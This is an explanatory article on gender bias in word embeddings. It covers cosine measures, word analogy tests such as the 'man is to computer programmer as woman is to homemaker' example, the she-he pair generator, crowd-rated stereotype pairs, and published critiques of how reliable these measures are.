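# Measuring and removing gender associations in word embeddings: analogy tests, projection scores and their reliability

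## Word vectors and the idea of measuring gender in them

A word embedding is a table that gives each word in a vocabulary a vector, which is a list of numbers. A program builds the table by processing a large body of text (a corpus) and adjusting the numbers according to which words occur near each other. "Doctor" and "surgeon" appear near similar words, so they get similar vectors. In the 2010s, software for tasks such as web search and sentiment analysis used these tables as a rough dictionary.

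Text also reflects its writers' assumptions about men and women, and some of these end up in the vectors. Since 2015 researchers have tried to detect these assumptions with simple geometry, for instance by checking whether "nurse" lies closer to "she" than to "he", and then to remove them. The approach is attractive because it seems to express a stereotype as a number. What researchers can conclude from that number depends on which words and formula they choose and on how the embedding was made.

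The early studies used static embeddings, which give each word one vector whatever sentence it appears in. The "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money share a vector. Language models such as BERT and GPT produce contextual embeddings, with a new vector for each occurrence of a word, and have displaced static embeddings in leading language systems. But in *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (natural language processing), van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) count the input embeddings of newer language models as static too. These embeddings form the table in which a model first looks up each piece of text. Researchers also still use static embeddings to study text. Garg and colleagues (2018) compared embeddings from different decades to follow stereotypes through the twentieth century, and GESIS, a German social science institute, has a tutorial in which researchers train vectors on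 a corpus and test them for bias.

### Length, inner product and cosine

Nearly every test in this field relies on three calculations. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each word vector has only two entries, and "she" is (4, 3), "he" is (3, 4) and "nurse" is (12, 5).

The *length* of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. "She" and "he" both have length 5, and "nurse" has length √(144 + 25) = 13. The *inner product* of two vectors is what comes from multiplying matching entries and adding up. For "nurse" and "she" it is 12 × 4 + 5 × 3 = 63, and for "nurse" and "he" it is 12 × 3 + 5 × 4 = 56. *Cosine similarity* is the inner product divided by both lengths:

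$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

This gives 63/65 ≈ 0.97 for "nurse" with "she" and 56/65 ≈ 0.86 for "nurse" with "he", so "nurse" leans female by about 0.11 on these numbers.

Doubling the "nurse" vector to (24, 10) leaves its direction and both cosines unchanged, but the inner products rise to 126 and 112, and the gap between them grows from 7 to 14. A researcher who uses cosines therefore treats length as irrelevant. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, object to this because a vector's length can hold information, including how common the word is.

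A single cosine is hard to interpret. On the page for Google's *word2vec*, the program used in many of the early studies, the nearest neighbour of "france" is "spain", with a cosine of 0.68, and the tenth nearest is "catalonia", with 0.53. Nobody can say how similar in meaning two words with a cosine of 0.53 are. Only comparisons between cosines are informative, so bias tests almost always use differences between them.

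### Learning vectors from neighbouring words

Skip-gram is the algorithm in the word2vec program that theorists have studied most. It moves through the corpus one word at a time and processes each word with its neighbours in a small window, say five words on either side. It keeps two vectors for every word, one for when the word is at the centre of the window and one for when it is a neighbour, and adjusts them until the centre word's vector predicts the neighbours well.

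Doing this exactly would require a sum over the whole vocabulary at every step. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, introduced a shortcut, negative sampling. For each pair that really occurs in the text, such as "nurse" with "hospital", the program draws *k* random words as decoys. It then changes the vectors so as to increase

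$$\log \sigma(c \cdot w) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \sigma(-n_i \cdot w), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

where *w* is the vector of the centre word, *c* that of the real neighbour and each *n* that of a decoy. The formula rewards a large inner product with the real neighbour and small ones with the decoys. Between two and twenty decoys per pair are enough, depending on the size of the corpus.

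GloVe, the other method behind the classic results, starts by counting. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, first fill in a table whose cells record how many times word *j* occurs near word *i*. Their motivating example concerns "ice" and "steam". In a corpus of six billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", while for "gas" the ratio was 0.085. For "water", which goes with both, and "fashion", which goes with neither, the ratios were close to one. Ratios of this kind pick out what distinguishes two words and cancel what they share. GloVe therefore looks for vectors whose inner products match the logarithms of the counts, up to a correction for each word:

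$$w_i \cdot \tilde{w}_j + b_i + \tilde{b}_j = \log X_{ij}$$

Subtracting the equation for "he" and "nurse" from the one for "she" and "nurse" gives a link to gender. If the fit were perfect, the inner product of the vector "she" minus "he" with the neighbour vector of "nurse" would equal the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of "nurse" appearing near "she" and the probability of it appearing near "he". This is the best reason to think that the difference between the vectors of two gendered words might measure a word's association with gender.

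Skip-gram never builds a table of counts, but it arrives at nearly the same place. In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, proved that the best solution for skip-gram with negative sampling satisfies

$$w \cdot c = \mathrm{PMI}(w, c) - \log k, \qquad \mathrm{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{P(w, c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}$$

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance. If "nurse" and "she" would occur together 10 times in a corpus by chance but actually do so 40 times, their PMI is log 4, or about 1.39. Both methods implicitly factorise a table of co-occurrence statistics into two smaller tables, one of word vectors and one of neighbour vectors, whose inner products approximately reproduce the original. The match is exact only if the vectors have enough entries. Vectors with a few hundred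 entries compress the table, which introduces errors, and skip-gram's errors are smallest for the most frequent word pairs.

### The Google News embedding

Most of the classic findings are based on one set of word vectors, which Google released in 2013. It covers 3 million words and phrases, each represented by 300 numbers. The word2vec program learned these vectors from about 100 billion words of news. Mikolov and colleagues merged words that occur together unusually often into single entries, so a phrase like "computer programmer" can have its own vector.

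Papers often describe these vectors as skip-gram vectors. But according to Cultural Cartography, a site that documents data for text analysis, Mikolov has said that they came from word2vec's other algorithm, continuous bag-of-words, which predicts a word from its surroundings rather than the reverse. The difference is small for most purposes, but it means that Levy and Goldberg's proof, which concerns skip-gram, does not strictly cover the embedding that the field has used most.

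### Why not simply count?

Counting how often a word follows "male" or "female" is a misleading way to measure its gender associations in a corpus, as Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) explain in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*. "Male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", and "female quarterback" is many times more frequent than "male quarterback", so raw counts would make "nurse" a more male word than "quarterback". This happens because writers state a person's gender when they expect it to surprise the reader and leave it out when they do not, a pattern that linguists call reporting bias.

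In the Google News embedding, however, "nurse" is closer to "female" than to "male". Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to embeddings' use of second-order information. Two words get similar vectors when they share neighbours, even if they never appear together, so "nurse" can resemble "female" through the other words that accompany both. They say only that embeddings may get around reporting bias in some cases. This caution is sensible because the misleading count of "male nurse" is still one of the cells in the table that the vectors approximate.

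### Three beginnings

The idea of treating gender as a direction in an embedding goes back at least to the blog post *Rejecting the gender binary* (Schmidt, 2015). Schmidt trained a skip-gram embedding on about 14 million student reviews of university teachers, subtracted the vector for "he" from the vector for "she", and looked for the words most similar to the result. "Ditzy", "flighty" and "goddess" were at the female end and "jerk" at the male end. Schmidt then removed the he–she and man–woman directions from every word vector to see what the language of the reviews would look like without its gender patterns. Before the removal, "guy" was the 1,826th nearest word to "she"; afterwards it was about the sixth.

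Bolukbasi and colleagues, who worked independently and credit Schmidt, had a more practical concern. They imagine a search engine ranking the web pages of two computer science students, which are identical except that one student is called John and the other Mary. If the engine relies on an embedding in which computing terms lie closer to male names, John's page comes first. Their remedy was to remove the gender component from words that ought to be neutral and keep it in words such as "queen". The analogy in their title made the subject famous. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020) argues that the answer in that analogy is not due to gender bias, but denies that embeddings are free of bias.

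The third starting point was psychology. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) based their method on the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words at speed and quick responses count as a sign that two ideas are linked in the mind. They replaced response time with cosine similarity. They wrote that finding "programmer" closer to "man" than to "woman" is "far from conclusive" evidence of a stereotype, because single words have several meanings and give noisy measurements. To address this, they compared groups of words, in a procedure they called the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT).

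### What should count as bias

"Queen" is closer to "woman" than to "man" because of what the word means. "Nurse" is also closer to "woman", but its definition does not require a nurse to be female. Bolukbasi and colleagues divide the vocabulary into gender-specific words, such as "brother" and "businesswoman", and gender-neutral ones, such as "flight attendant" and "shoes". They argue that unequal distances from a neutral word to "woman" and "man" suggest bias. Closeness to "woman" alone does not, they argue, since a nurse is a human being and the word "nurse" is fairly close to "man" as well.

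Co-occurrence statistics cannot separate words gendered by definition from words gendered by stereotype. Ethayarajh and colleagues call a word unbiased if its statistics are the same for both members of a gender pair, such as "male" and "female", and they point out that "biased" in this sense covers both kinds of word. Someone has to decide which kind a word is, and some words are hard to classify. Bolukbasi and colleagues, for example, describe "beard" and "uterus" as only arguably gender-specific.

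Bolukbasi et al. (2016) distinguish direct from indirect bias. Direct bias is an association between a neutral word and a gendered one, such as "nurse" and "she". Indirect bias is an association between two neutral words that arises from gender. In the Google News embedding, "receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football", probably because "receptionist" and "softball" both lean female. This association would remain even if "she", "woman" and every other gendered word were deleted from the embedding.

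Indirect bias is much harder to measure, because words that share a gender association may have other things in common. "Mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male in the embedding, but they would be similar even without stereotypes. Bolukbasi and colleagues estimate gender's share of the similarity by removing the gender component from both words and checking how much of their similarity disappears, so the estimate is only as good as that component. By this method, gender accounts for 67% of the similarity between "softball" and "receptionist", 20% for "softball" and "bookkeeper", and about zero for "softball" and "pitcher".

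### Two genders

Almost all of these tests assume that there are exactly two genders. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty in Word Embedding Bias Estimation*, acknowledge that the standard gender word list they use leaves out non-binary categories. The assumption is also part of the mathematics, because subtracting "he" from "she" produces a single line with a male end and a female end, and the test gives every word a position on it. A position on that line cannot represent a stereotype about non-binary people. A score near zero is also ambiguous, since the word could be strongly associated with both women and men or have nothing to do with people.

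### Reliability and validity

Researchers cannot directly observe a stereotype in an embedding, so they infer it from distances between vectors, much as psychologists infer intelligence from answers to test questions. Van der Wal and colleagues propose judging such inferences by psychologists' standards. They distinguish the construct, the hidden property of interest, from its operationalisation, the procedure used to measure it. For example, gender bias is a construct, and the difference between two cosine similarities is one operationalisation of it.

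*Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (Du, Fang and Nguyen, 2021) defines reliability as the extent to which a measure gives consistent results, and checks it in several ways. The score of "nurse" should stay roughly the same when the embedding is retrained on the same corpus with different random choices. Different scoring formulas, which the paper treats like examiners marking the same exam, should agree on which words lean female and by how much. Words meant to represent one topic, such as "poetry" and "drama" for the arts, should show similar gender associations.

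A measure is valid if it captures what its users say it captures. A reliable measure is not necessarily valid. A formula intended to measure gender could return the same score for a word every time, yet reflect only how common the word is.

Some critics want to drop the construct of "bias" because they think it is too vague, and would rather researchers study definite things such as the harm a system does to its users. Van der Wal and colleagues agree that harm arises only when a system interacts with people. But they still want to measure bias inside the system, because someone who finds a translation program turning every nurse into a woman needs to trace the cause, and because a system that behaves well in one application may not do so in the next. They add that psychologists have learned a good deal about intelligence without agreeing on a definition. Their defence depends on internal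 measures that work, and they warn that a poor measure showing little or no bias could create a false sense of security.

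## Analogy tests and what their answers show

An analogy query gives a program three words, and the program must find a fourth. To complete "man is to king as woman is to X", the program takes the vector for "king", subtracts the one for "man", adds the one for "woman" and looks for the word with the nearest vector, which is "queen". Researchers first used such queries to judge how good an embedding was. Their usual benchmark, the Google analogy test set, contains 19,544 questions with one correct answer each. The answers complete analogies such as "Paris is to France as Tokyo is to Japan" and "car is to cars as table is to tables".

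Bolukbasi and colleagues tested the Google News embedding with a different kind of analogy, one with no correct answer to look up. "Father is to doctor as mother is to X" gave "nurse", and "man is to computer programmer as woman is to X" gave "homemaker". Readers need to know how the program arrived at "homemaker" to decide what it shows.

### Adding and multiplying similarities

Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the vectors of the three given words in "A is to B as C is to D". The standard method, 3CosAdd, returns the word whose vector *d* has the highest value of

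$$\cos(d,\; b - a + c)$$

When all word vectors have length one, this is the same as picking the word with the highest value of

$$\cos(d, b) - \cos(d, a) + \cos(d, c)$$

as Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, showed. The program is looking for a word that resembles "king" and "woman" but not "man". It never works out how "man" relates to "king"; it only adds up three similarities. It also treats B and C alike, so "man is to king as woman is to X" and "man is to woman as king is to X" are one and the same query.

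For questions about gender it helps to group the terms differently:

$$d \cdot b \; + \; d \cdot (c - a)$$

If A is "man", B is "computer programmer" and C is "woman", the left-hand part is a candidate's similarity to "computer programmer". The right-hand part, the woman-minus-man difference, is how much more similar the candidate is to "woman" than to "man". A high value on either part can make a word the top-scoring answer.

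One large term in a sum can swamp the others. Levy and Goldberg's example is "London is to England as Baghdad is to X". 3CosAdd answers "Mosul", another city, because Mosul's cosine with "Baghdad" is 0.755 and Iraq's is only 0.631. Iraq's slightly greater similarity to "England" cannot make up the gap. They therefore proposed 3CosMul, which multiplies and divides:

$$\frac{\cos(d, b)\,\cos(d, c)}{\cos(d, a) + 0.001}$$

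The 0.001 prevents division by zero. With this formula, Iraq scores 0.736 and Mosul 0.691. But cosines between embedding vectors can be negative, so in practice Levy and Goldberg first rescale them to run from 0 to 1. After rescaling, Mosul again scores higher than Iraq, by 0.87 to 0.83. Over the whole Google test set, the method raised accuracy from 62.7% to 66.7% in an embedding they trained on Wikipedia.

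Plain co-occurrence statistics, with no trained embedding, gave a score of 68.2%. The regularities that analogy queries detect are therefore largely present in the co-occurrence counts, and training preserves them.

### A generator that needs only "she" and "he"

With 3CosAdd and 3CosMul, the researcher has to supply a word such as "doctor", and usually has some idea of what will come back. Bolukbasi and colleagues also built a generator that starts from "she" and "he" alone and searches for pairs of words, *x* and *y*, such that "she is to *x* as he is to *y*". It scores each pair by

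$$S(x, y) = \begin{cases} \cos(\text{she} - \text{he},\; x - y) & \text{if } \|x - y\| \le \delta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A pair scores well if the step from *y* to *x* points the same way as the step from "he" to "she". The lengths of the two steps make no difference. The threshold δ (delta), which Bolukbasi and colleagues set to 1, keeps the two words from being too far apart. For vectors of length one, distance and cosine are tied together by

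$$\|x - y\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(x, y)$$

so a distance of at most 1 means a cosine of at least 0.5.

Without the threshold, the method gives "her" as the best-scoring partner for almost any third word supplied with "he" and "she", because "her" differs from an arbitrary word mainly in being much more feminine. Levy and Goldberg had already met this problem when they used the same cosine with no limit on distance. It solved only 14.5% of the Google questions, and they explain that a query about "king" would tend to return feminine words unrelated to royalty. But on a different test, which supplied candidates that were already related, it beat 3CosAdd by 44.8% to 38.5%. The direction of a difference vector therefore seems to be informative once something else ensures that the words are related.

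### What crowd workers made of the pairs

Bolukbasi and colleagues ran the generator on the 26,377 lower-case words and short phrases among the 50,000 most frequent entries in the Google News embedding. They then showed the 150 highest-scoring pairs to workers in the United States on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small tasks. Ten workers judged each pair on whether it made sense as an analogy and whether it reflected a gender stereotype.

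By the paper's count, at least five workers found 72 of the pairs appropriate, and at least five found 29 of them stereotyped. The second figure seems to be a count of pairs with six or more votes, since the full list of votes has 29 of those and 38 with five or more. Some examples:

| Pair (she : he) | Votes for "appropriate" | Votes for "stereotype" |
|---|---|---|
| sister : brother | 10 | 0 |
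| queen : king | 10 | 0 |
| handbag : briefcase | 8 | 3 |
| hairdresser : barber | 6 | 5 |
| softball : baseball | 4 | 8 |
| nurse : surgeon | 1 | 9 |
| midwife : doctor | 1 | 10 |
| pink : red | 0 | 3 |
| sexism : racism | 0 | 3 |

The other 49 pairs, about a third of the list, belong to neither group. Most of the appropriate pairs are words that differ in gender by definition, which a method that follows the she–he direction should find.

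The 29 stereotyped pairs are 19% of the list, but that percentage can't be applied to the whole embedding, because the list contains only the top 150 of the almost 700 million ordered pairs that a vocabulary of 26,377 words allows. The questionnaire may also have influenced the workers. It gave "doctor : man :: nurse : woman" as an example of a stereotype, and the pairs they then rated included "nurse : surgeon" and "registered nurse : physician". It would help to know how workers rate pairs that the generator produces from two words unrelated to gender, because people asked to look for stereotypes may find them in many pairs of similar words. Still, suggestion does not easily explain "sewing : carpentry", since nine of ten workers recognised the stereotype and the generator had placed the two words in the stereotypical order before anyone saw them.

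Bolukbasi and colleagues later used the same ratings to judge whether their removal procedure had worked.

### The rule against returning an input word

The original word2vec program, the popular software library gensim and Bolukbasi and colleagues' own code all apply an input-exclusion rule, which forbids a query from returning any of the words in the question. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, point out what this does to questions about gender. The unbiased way to complete "man is to doctor as woman is to X" is arguably "doctor", and the code cannot give that answer. They rewrote the programs to allow it and ran the best-known queries again on the Google News embedding:

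| Query | 3CosAdd with the rule | 3CosAdd without it |
|---|---|---|
| man : doctor, woman : X | gynecologist | doctor |
| he : doctor, she : X | nurse | doctor |
| man : computer programmer, woman : X | homemaker | computer programmer |

3CosMul gave the same six answers. The generator's formula includes the rule. If *x* and *y* are the same word, their difference is zero and has no direction, so the pair gets a score of 0.

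Programmers exclude a query's input words from its possible answers because analogy queries hardly work otherwise, not to manufacture bias. When Nissim and colleagues lifted this rule, accuracy on the Google test set fell from 0.74 to 0.21 for 3CosAdd and from 0.75 to 0.47 for 3CosMul. Without the rule, 3CosAdd tends to return "king" for "man is to king as woman is to X".

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tested skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia and other web text and found that a query allowed to return the question's own words almost always does. For questions such as "debug is to debugging as scream is to X", it returned the third word ("scream" in this example) 93% of the time and the second word 5% of the time. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, got much the same result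 on a harder test set with 40 kinds of relation. Adding the difference between the vectors of two related words usually moves the query too little to reach a new word.

Linzen concedes that a person solving an analogy would also rule out the words in the question. But when a programmer writes that rule into the code, a correct answer is due partly to the code, not just to the geometry of the embedding.

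The rule against returning a word from the question causes errors when that word is the right answer. Rogers and colleagues give the example "snow is to white as sugar is to X", where the answer is "white". Nissim and colleagues think "man is to doctor as woman is to X" may be another such question. Read as a question about grammar, like "he is to actor as she is to X", its only correct answer is "doctor", because English uses that word for both sexes. Read as a question about meaning, it could have several interpretations. The ten highest-ranked answers include "gynecologist", "obstetrician" and "midwife", whose patients are women, so the results may reflect the patient's gender rather than the doctor's. Similarly, without this rule, the program completes "man is to doctor as dog is to X" with "veterinarian", which relates to dogs as patients.

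The answer "nurse" is poor evidence that the embedding does not associate women with "doctor", because the code excluded "doctor" from the possible answers. But getting "doctor" without that exclusion is no better as evidence of fairness. Nissim and colleagues call the unrestricted results "arguably less biased", yet a formula that pairs "woman" with "king" would also pair "woman" with "doctor", however strongly the embedding associated doctors with men. They object to using analogies to measure bias, but do not deny that embeddings contain human biases.

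### Similarity or gender?

In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson argue that the answers to analogy tests may have little to do with gender because the vectors for "man" and "woman" are so close. For the analogy "A is to B as C is to ?", the query point *b* − *a* + *c* approaches *b* as *c* approaches *a*, so when A and C are very similar, the query amounts to a search for neighbours of B. In the Google News embedding, "man" and "woman" have a cosine of 0.77, and each is the other's nearest neighbour. "Computer programmer" and "homemaker" have a cosine of 0.50, while randomly chosen pairs of words average 0.13.

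With vectors of length one, these figures are almost enough to reconstruct the famous analogy. The length of the vector "woman" minus "man" is

$$\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.77} \approx 0.68$$

and no vector of length one can have an inner product with it greater than that. The two scores are therefore

$$\text{homemaker:}\quad 0.50 + \text{homemaker}\cdot(\text{woman} - \text{man}) \;\le\; 0.50 + 0.68 = 1.18$$

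$$\text{programmer:}\quad 1 + \text{programmer}\cdot(\text{woman} - \text{man}) \;\approx\; 1$$

"Homemaker" could reach 1.18 only if it pointed exactly along the line from "man" to "woman", and ordinary words fall far short of that. When Zhang and colleagues calculated differences of this kind for about 48,000 frequent words and ten gender pairs, the standard deviation was 0.053. Because these differences are so small, the second score is close to 1. To overtake "computer programmer", "homemaker" would have to lean towards "woman" by 0.50 more than "computer programmer" does, which is over nine standard deviations. The code therefore returns "computer programmer" when that is allowed as an answer.

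When the code forbids "computer programmer" as an answer, the main candidates are words similar to it. A word with the average similarity of 0.13 is 0.37 below "homemaker" and would need an exceptionally strong association with "woman" to score as high.

Zhang and colleagues then tried the query on words that have no connection with gender. "Man is to apple as woman is to X" gives "apples", which fits the format of a gender analogy but expresses a different relation, singular to plural. For each of 550 word pairs from the Google test set, excluding the family terms, they asked "man is to *x* as woman is to what?", where *x* was the first word of the pair. The query returned the second word for 22% of all the pairs and 76% of the singular-plural pairs.

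Linzen's controls also suggest that a program can answer analogy questions correctly just because the answer is close to the third word. A program that ignored the first two words and returned the nearest neighbour of the third got 70% of the plural questions right. Even a program that subtracted the difference between the first two words instead of adding it got 45%. Rogers and colleagues found that the accuracy of both 3CosAdd and 3CosMul dropped as the distance between the third word and the correct answer increased.

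These experiments show that similarity accounts for much, but not all, of the analogy method's accuracy. Across the whole Google test set, Linzen's additive query scored 0.60, while the nearest neighbour alone scored only about 0.24. The gap is similar in the Google News embedding, where Zhang and colleagues solved 22% of their pairs with "man" and "woman" supplying an irrelevant relation, and Nissim and colleagues solved 74% of the test questions with a relevant one. These two figures count slightly different things, but that cannot explain such a large difference. The method also handles gender fairly well when it is part of a word's definition. Levy and Goldberg's 3CosMul correctly answered 76% of the questions about pairs such as "groom" and "bride".

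Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the homemaker analogy "is not due to gender bias" is stronger than their results support. A cosine of 0.77 is some way from the limit in their proof. The query point lies 0.68 from "computer programmer", compared with a distance of 1 for "homemaker", so the shift is not negligible. The cosine of 0.50 explains why "homemaker" was a candidate, but not why it was the answer. If any other permitted word is more similar to "computer programmer", "homemaker" can only have ranked above it because it lies further in the direction from "man" to "woman". Nissim and colleagues also report that "woman is to doctor as man is to X" gives different results from the usual query, which could not happen if similarity to "doctor" alone determined the answer.

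Zhang and colleagues suspect that the similarity between "computer programmer" and "homemaker" is noise, since they see no obvious linguistic relationship between the words. But both describe what a person does for most of the day, which is a good reason for them to be near each other in an embedding.

When the exclusion rule applies, the query leaves "computer programmer" out of the comparison, so it would return some other word even if "computer programmer" leaned female. The answer indicates that "homemaker" is fairly similar to "computer programmer" and closer to "woman" than the other candidates are, but most people who quote the analogy take it as a statement about programmers.

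### Does the objection reach the generator?

Zhang and colleagues also apply their argument to the she–he generator. They write its distance limit as an equation, ‖*x* − *y*‖ = 1, which would fix the cosine of every pair at 0.5. Since "she" and "he" are similar, with a cosine of 0.61, they conclude that the method "is simply returning word pairs with a high similarity".

The limit is an upper bound on distance, so a pair's cosine can be 0.5 or higher. Part of the objection still holds. Every pair that the generator produces has to be far more similar than two random words, so it is unsurprising that "nurse" and "surgeon" belong to the same field. Bolukbasi and colleagues imposed this requirement deliberately, because people find similar things easier to compare.

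The rest of the objection fails because similarity determines only which pairs are eligible, and the generator ranks those pairs by direction. The closeness of "she" and "he" does not affect this ranking either. It shortens their difference vector, which weakens the vector's influence in 3CosAdd, but cosine does not depend on length.

Bolukbasi and colleagues compared their analogy generator with an additive method, which ranked pairs by how little *x* − *y* differed from "she" minus "he" in length and direction together. For a single missing word, this method is equivalent to 3CosAdd. After setting aside pairs with gender-specific words, they looked at the leading pairs that only one of the two methods had found. The additive method produced "seventh : sixth", "tripled : doubled" and "unemployment rate : jobless rate". Zhang and colleagues' description fits these pairs, which are near-synonyms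 and neighbouring numbers with no visible link to gender. The generator produced "volleyball : football", "interior designer : architect" and "cupcakes : pizzas".

### Distance limits and vocabulary cut-offs

The generator has settings of its own, and its answers change with them. Nissim and colleagues fixed one word of the pair as "doctor", used "man" and "woman" in place of "he" and "she", and varied the distance limit and the number of frequent words that the program could choose from. These are some of the answers to "man is to doctor as woman is to X":

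| Distance limit | 10,000 words | 50,000 words | 100,000 words | 500,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.8 | doctors | doctors | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| δ = 0.9 | nurse | nurse | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| δ = 1.0 | nurse | midwife | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| δ = 1.1 | nurse | midwife | gynecologist | nurse midwife |
| δ = 1.2 | woman | woman | gynecologist | nurse midwife |

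With Bolukbasi and colleagues' settings, a limit of 1 and a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the answer is "midwife". A limit of 0.8 requires a cosine of at least 0.68 with "doctor", and in a small vocabulary little besides the plural is that close. Nissim and colleagues describe the answer "doctors" as not biased at all, but it appears because the limit excludes almost every other word, as in the apple and apples case. A limit of 1.2 requires a cosine of only 0.28, which allows the answer "woman". This is the same failure as the very common answer "her", since both are very feminine words that have little to do with medicine.

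There is no principled way to choose the limit, because these questions have no correct answers to tune it against. Bolukbasi and colleagues say only that a limit of 1 often works well in practice.

The effect of the vocabulary is even more arbitrary. "Gynecologist" is the 51,839th most frequent entry in the embedding, so a cut-off at 50,000 removes it and makes "midwife" the answer instead. "Midwife" sounds like a stereotype about who becomes a doctor, while "gynecologist" names a kind of doctor. Nissim and colleagues note that nobody gave a reason for the cut-off.

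"Computer programmer" ranks 57,255th, so the cut-off removes it too. The analogy in the title of Bolukbasi and colleagues' paper therefore cannot have come from their generator. It came from 3CosAdd, and it is not among the 150 pairs the workers rated. Applied to the full vocabulary, the generator's formula completes the analogy with "schoolteacher".

### Choosing the question and the answer

People who ask "man is to doctor as woman is to X" generally expect a biased answer, and few ask the question the other way round. The program returns a ranked list of words, and they can report the top one or a more striking one from further down. Nissim and colleagues use a paper on race and religion as an example of the problems this can cause.

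Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, extended Bolukbasi and colleagues' removal procedure to categories with more than two groups, using embeddings trained on Reddit posts. They offered the analogy in their title as evidence of bias against Black people, but they had accidentally run the query backwards. The program had computed "caucasian is to criminal as black is to X", and they had found "police" among the answers. Nissim and colleagues confirmed the mistake with them. The embedding had produced the reverse of the published analogy, yet they had taken the result as evidence of the bias they expected. "Police" probably appeared because it occurs in similar texts to "criminal", which would make it a strong candidate in either direction.

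Manzini and colleagues corrected the query and replaced the examples in later versions of their paper, but kept the title. The president of the Association for Computational Linguistics showed analogies from the paper in the opening speech of the association's 2019 conference.

Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce the new examples with the same embeddings. One analogy in the final version is "black is to homeless as caucasian is to servicemen". With 3CosAdd and no exclusion rule, "servicemen" ranked about 212th on average. In another, "christian is to familial as muslim is to warzone", "warzone" ranked 7,172nd. They could not reasonably reproduce four of the six examples with any of the three formulas, even when they accepted any word in the top ten.

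As a precaution, Manzini and colleagues trained five embeddings on the same text and kept only the analogies that all five produced. This protects against chance results from a single training run, but not against picking analogies from far down a list of results. Their evidence that the removal procedure works comes from average cosine distances between words for groups and words for stereotypes, so it does not depend on the analogies.

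Nissim and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports the tenth answer also print the nine ranked above it. This would have exposed most of these problems, because in many of the lists the top answer is the word in the question.

### What the generator has in its favour

Most of these criticisms apply to questions that a researcher composes. Bolukbasi and colleagues' generator needs no target word, so nobody can steer it by asking about doctors rather than dentists. Nissim and colleagues accept that it is "much less prone to subjective choices". Its users still choose the distance limit, the vocabulary and the gender pair, but Bolukbasi and colleagues at least explain their choice of pair. They use "she" and "he" because these words are frequent and have fewer other meanings than "man", which can also refer to humanity. People outside the research team judged the output, and the paper's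 appendix lists all 150 pairs, including the nonsensical ones, with the votes each received.

The table of settings is also limited evidence against the generator, because it follows a single question about doctors, which Nissim and colleagues present as a brief illustration. It does not show how many of the 150 pairs would change under a different limit or a larger vocabulary. Until someone checks that, the ratings support only the claim that, in this embedding and at these settings, a fair number of the pairs of similar words whose difference lines up best with "she" minus "he" are ones Americans recognise as stereotypes. This is evidence of gender stereotypes in the embedding, but it does not measure how strong or how common they are.

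The inner product of "computer programmer" with "woman" minus "man" directly measures that term's gender association, which the analogy query does not report. The calculation involves no fourth word, so it needs neither an exclusion rule nor a distance limit. However, the difference vector must represent gender, and one pair of words may not provide such a vector. In Nissim and colleagues' queries for "doctor", the pair "he" and "she" returned "nurse", while "man" and "woman" returned "gynecologist".

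Rogers and colleagues found the same inconsistency in a relation much more regular than gender. They used ten other verbs, each paired with its "re-" form, to try to get from "marry" to "remarry". Only "apply" and "reapply" gave the right answer. "Acquire" and "reacquire" gave "fiancée", "tell" and "retell" gave "betrothed", and the other seven pairs gave "eloped", "marries" or "marrying".

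## Estimating a gender direction from pairs of words

The simplest gender direction is the difference between two word vectors. In the invented example from the first section, "she" is (4, 3) and "he" is (3, 4), so "she" minus "he" is (1, −1), and words further in that direction count as more female. Bolukbasi and colleagues used this single pair to rank occupations and generate analogies. In a workshop paper, *Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) also tried "man" and "woman" and got similar but noisier results, which they attributed to the words having several meanings.

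A direction built from several pairs should depend less on the quirks of any one word. Bolukbasi and colleagues chose ten pairs and checked each against human judgement. They asked crowd workers for words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and for words that reflect stereotypes, such as "sewing" and "football". From each list they kept the 50 most frequent female suggestions and the 50 most frequent male ones. A pair classifies a word as female if the word is closer to the pair's female member than to its male one. These are the shares of words that each pair classified correctly:

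| Pair | Gendered by definition | Stereotyped |
|---|---|---|
| she, he | 92% | 89% |
| her, his | 84% | 87% |
| woman, man | 90% | 83% |
| Mary, John | 75% | 87% |
| herself, himself | 93% | 89% |
| daughter, son | 93% | 91% |
| mother, father | 91% | 85% |
| gal, guy | 85% | 85% |
| girl, boy | 90% | 86% |
| female, male | 84% | 75% |

Each list has 100 words, so a one-point gap is a single word, and the order of the best pairs means little. The pair "female" and "male" did poorly, however. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that both words lie on the female side of their final gender direction, with "female" further along, and they guess that this is due to phrases such as "male nurse". If so, the reporting bias that makes raw counts misleading also affects the vectors.

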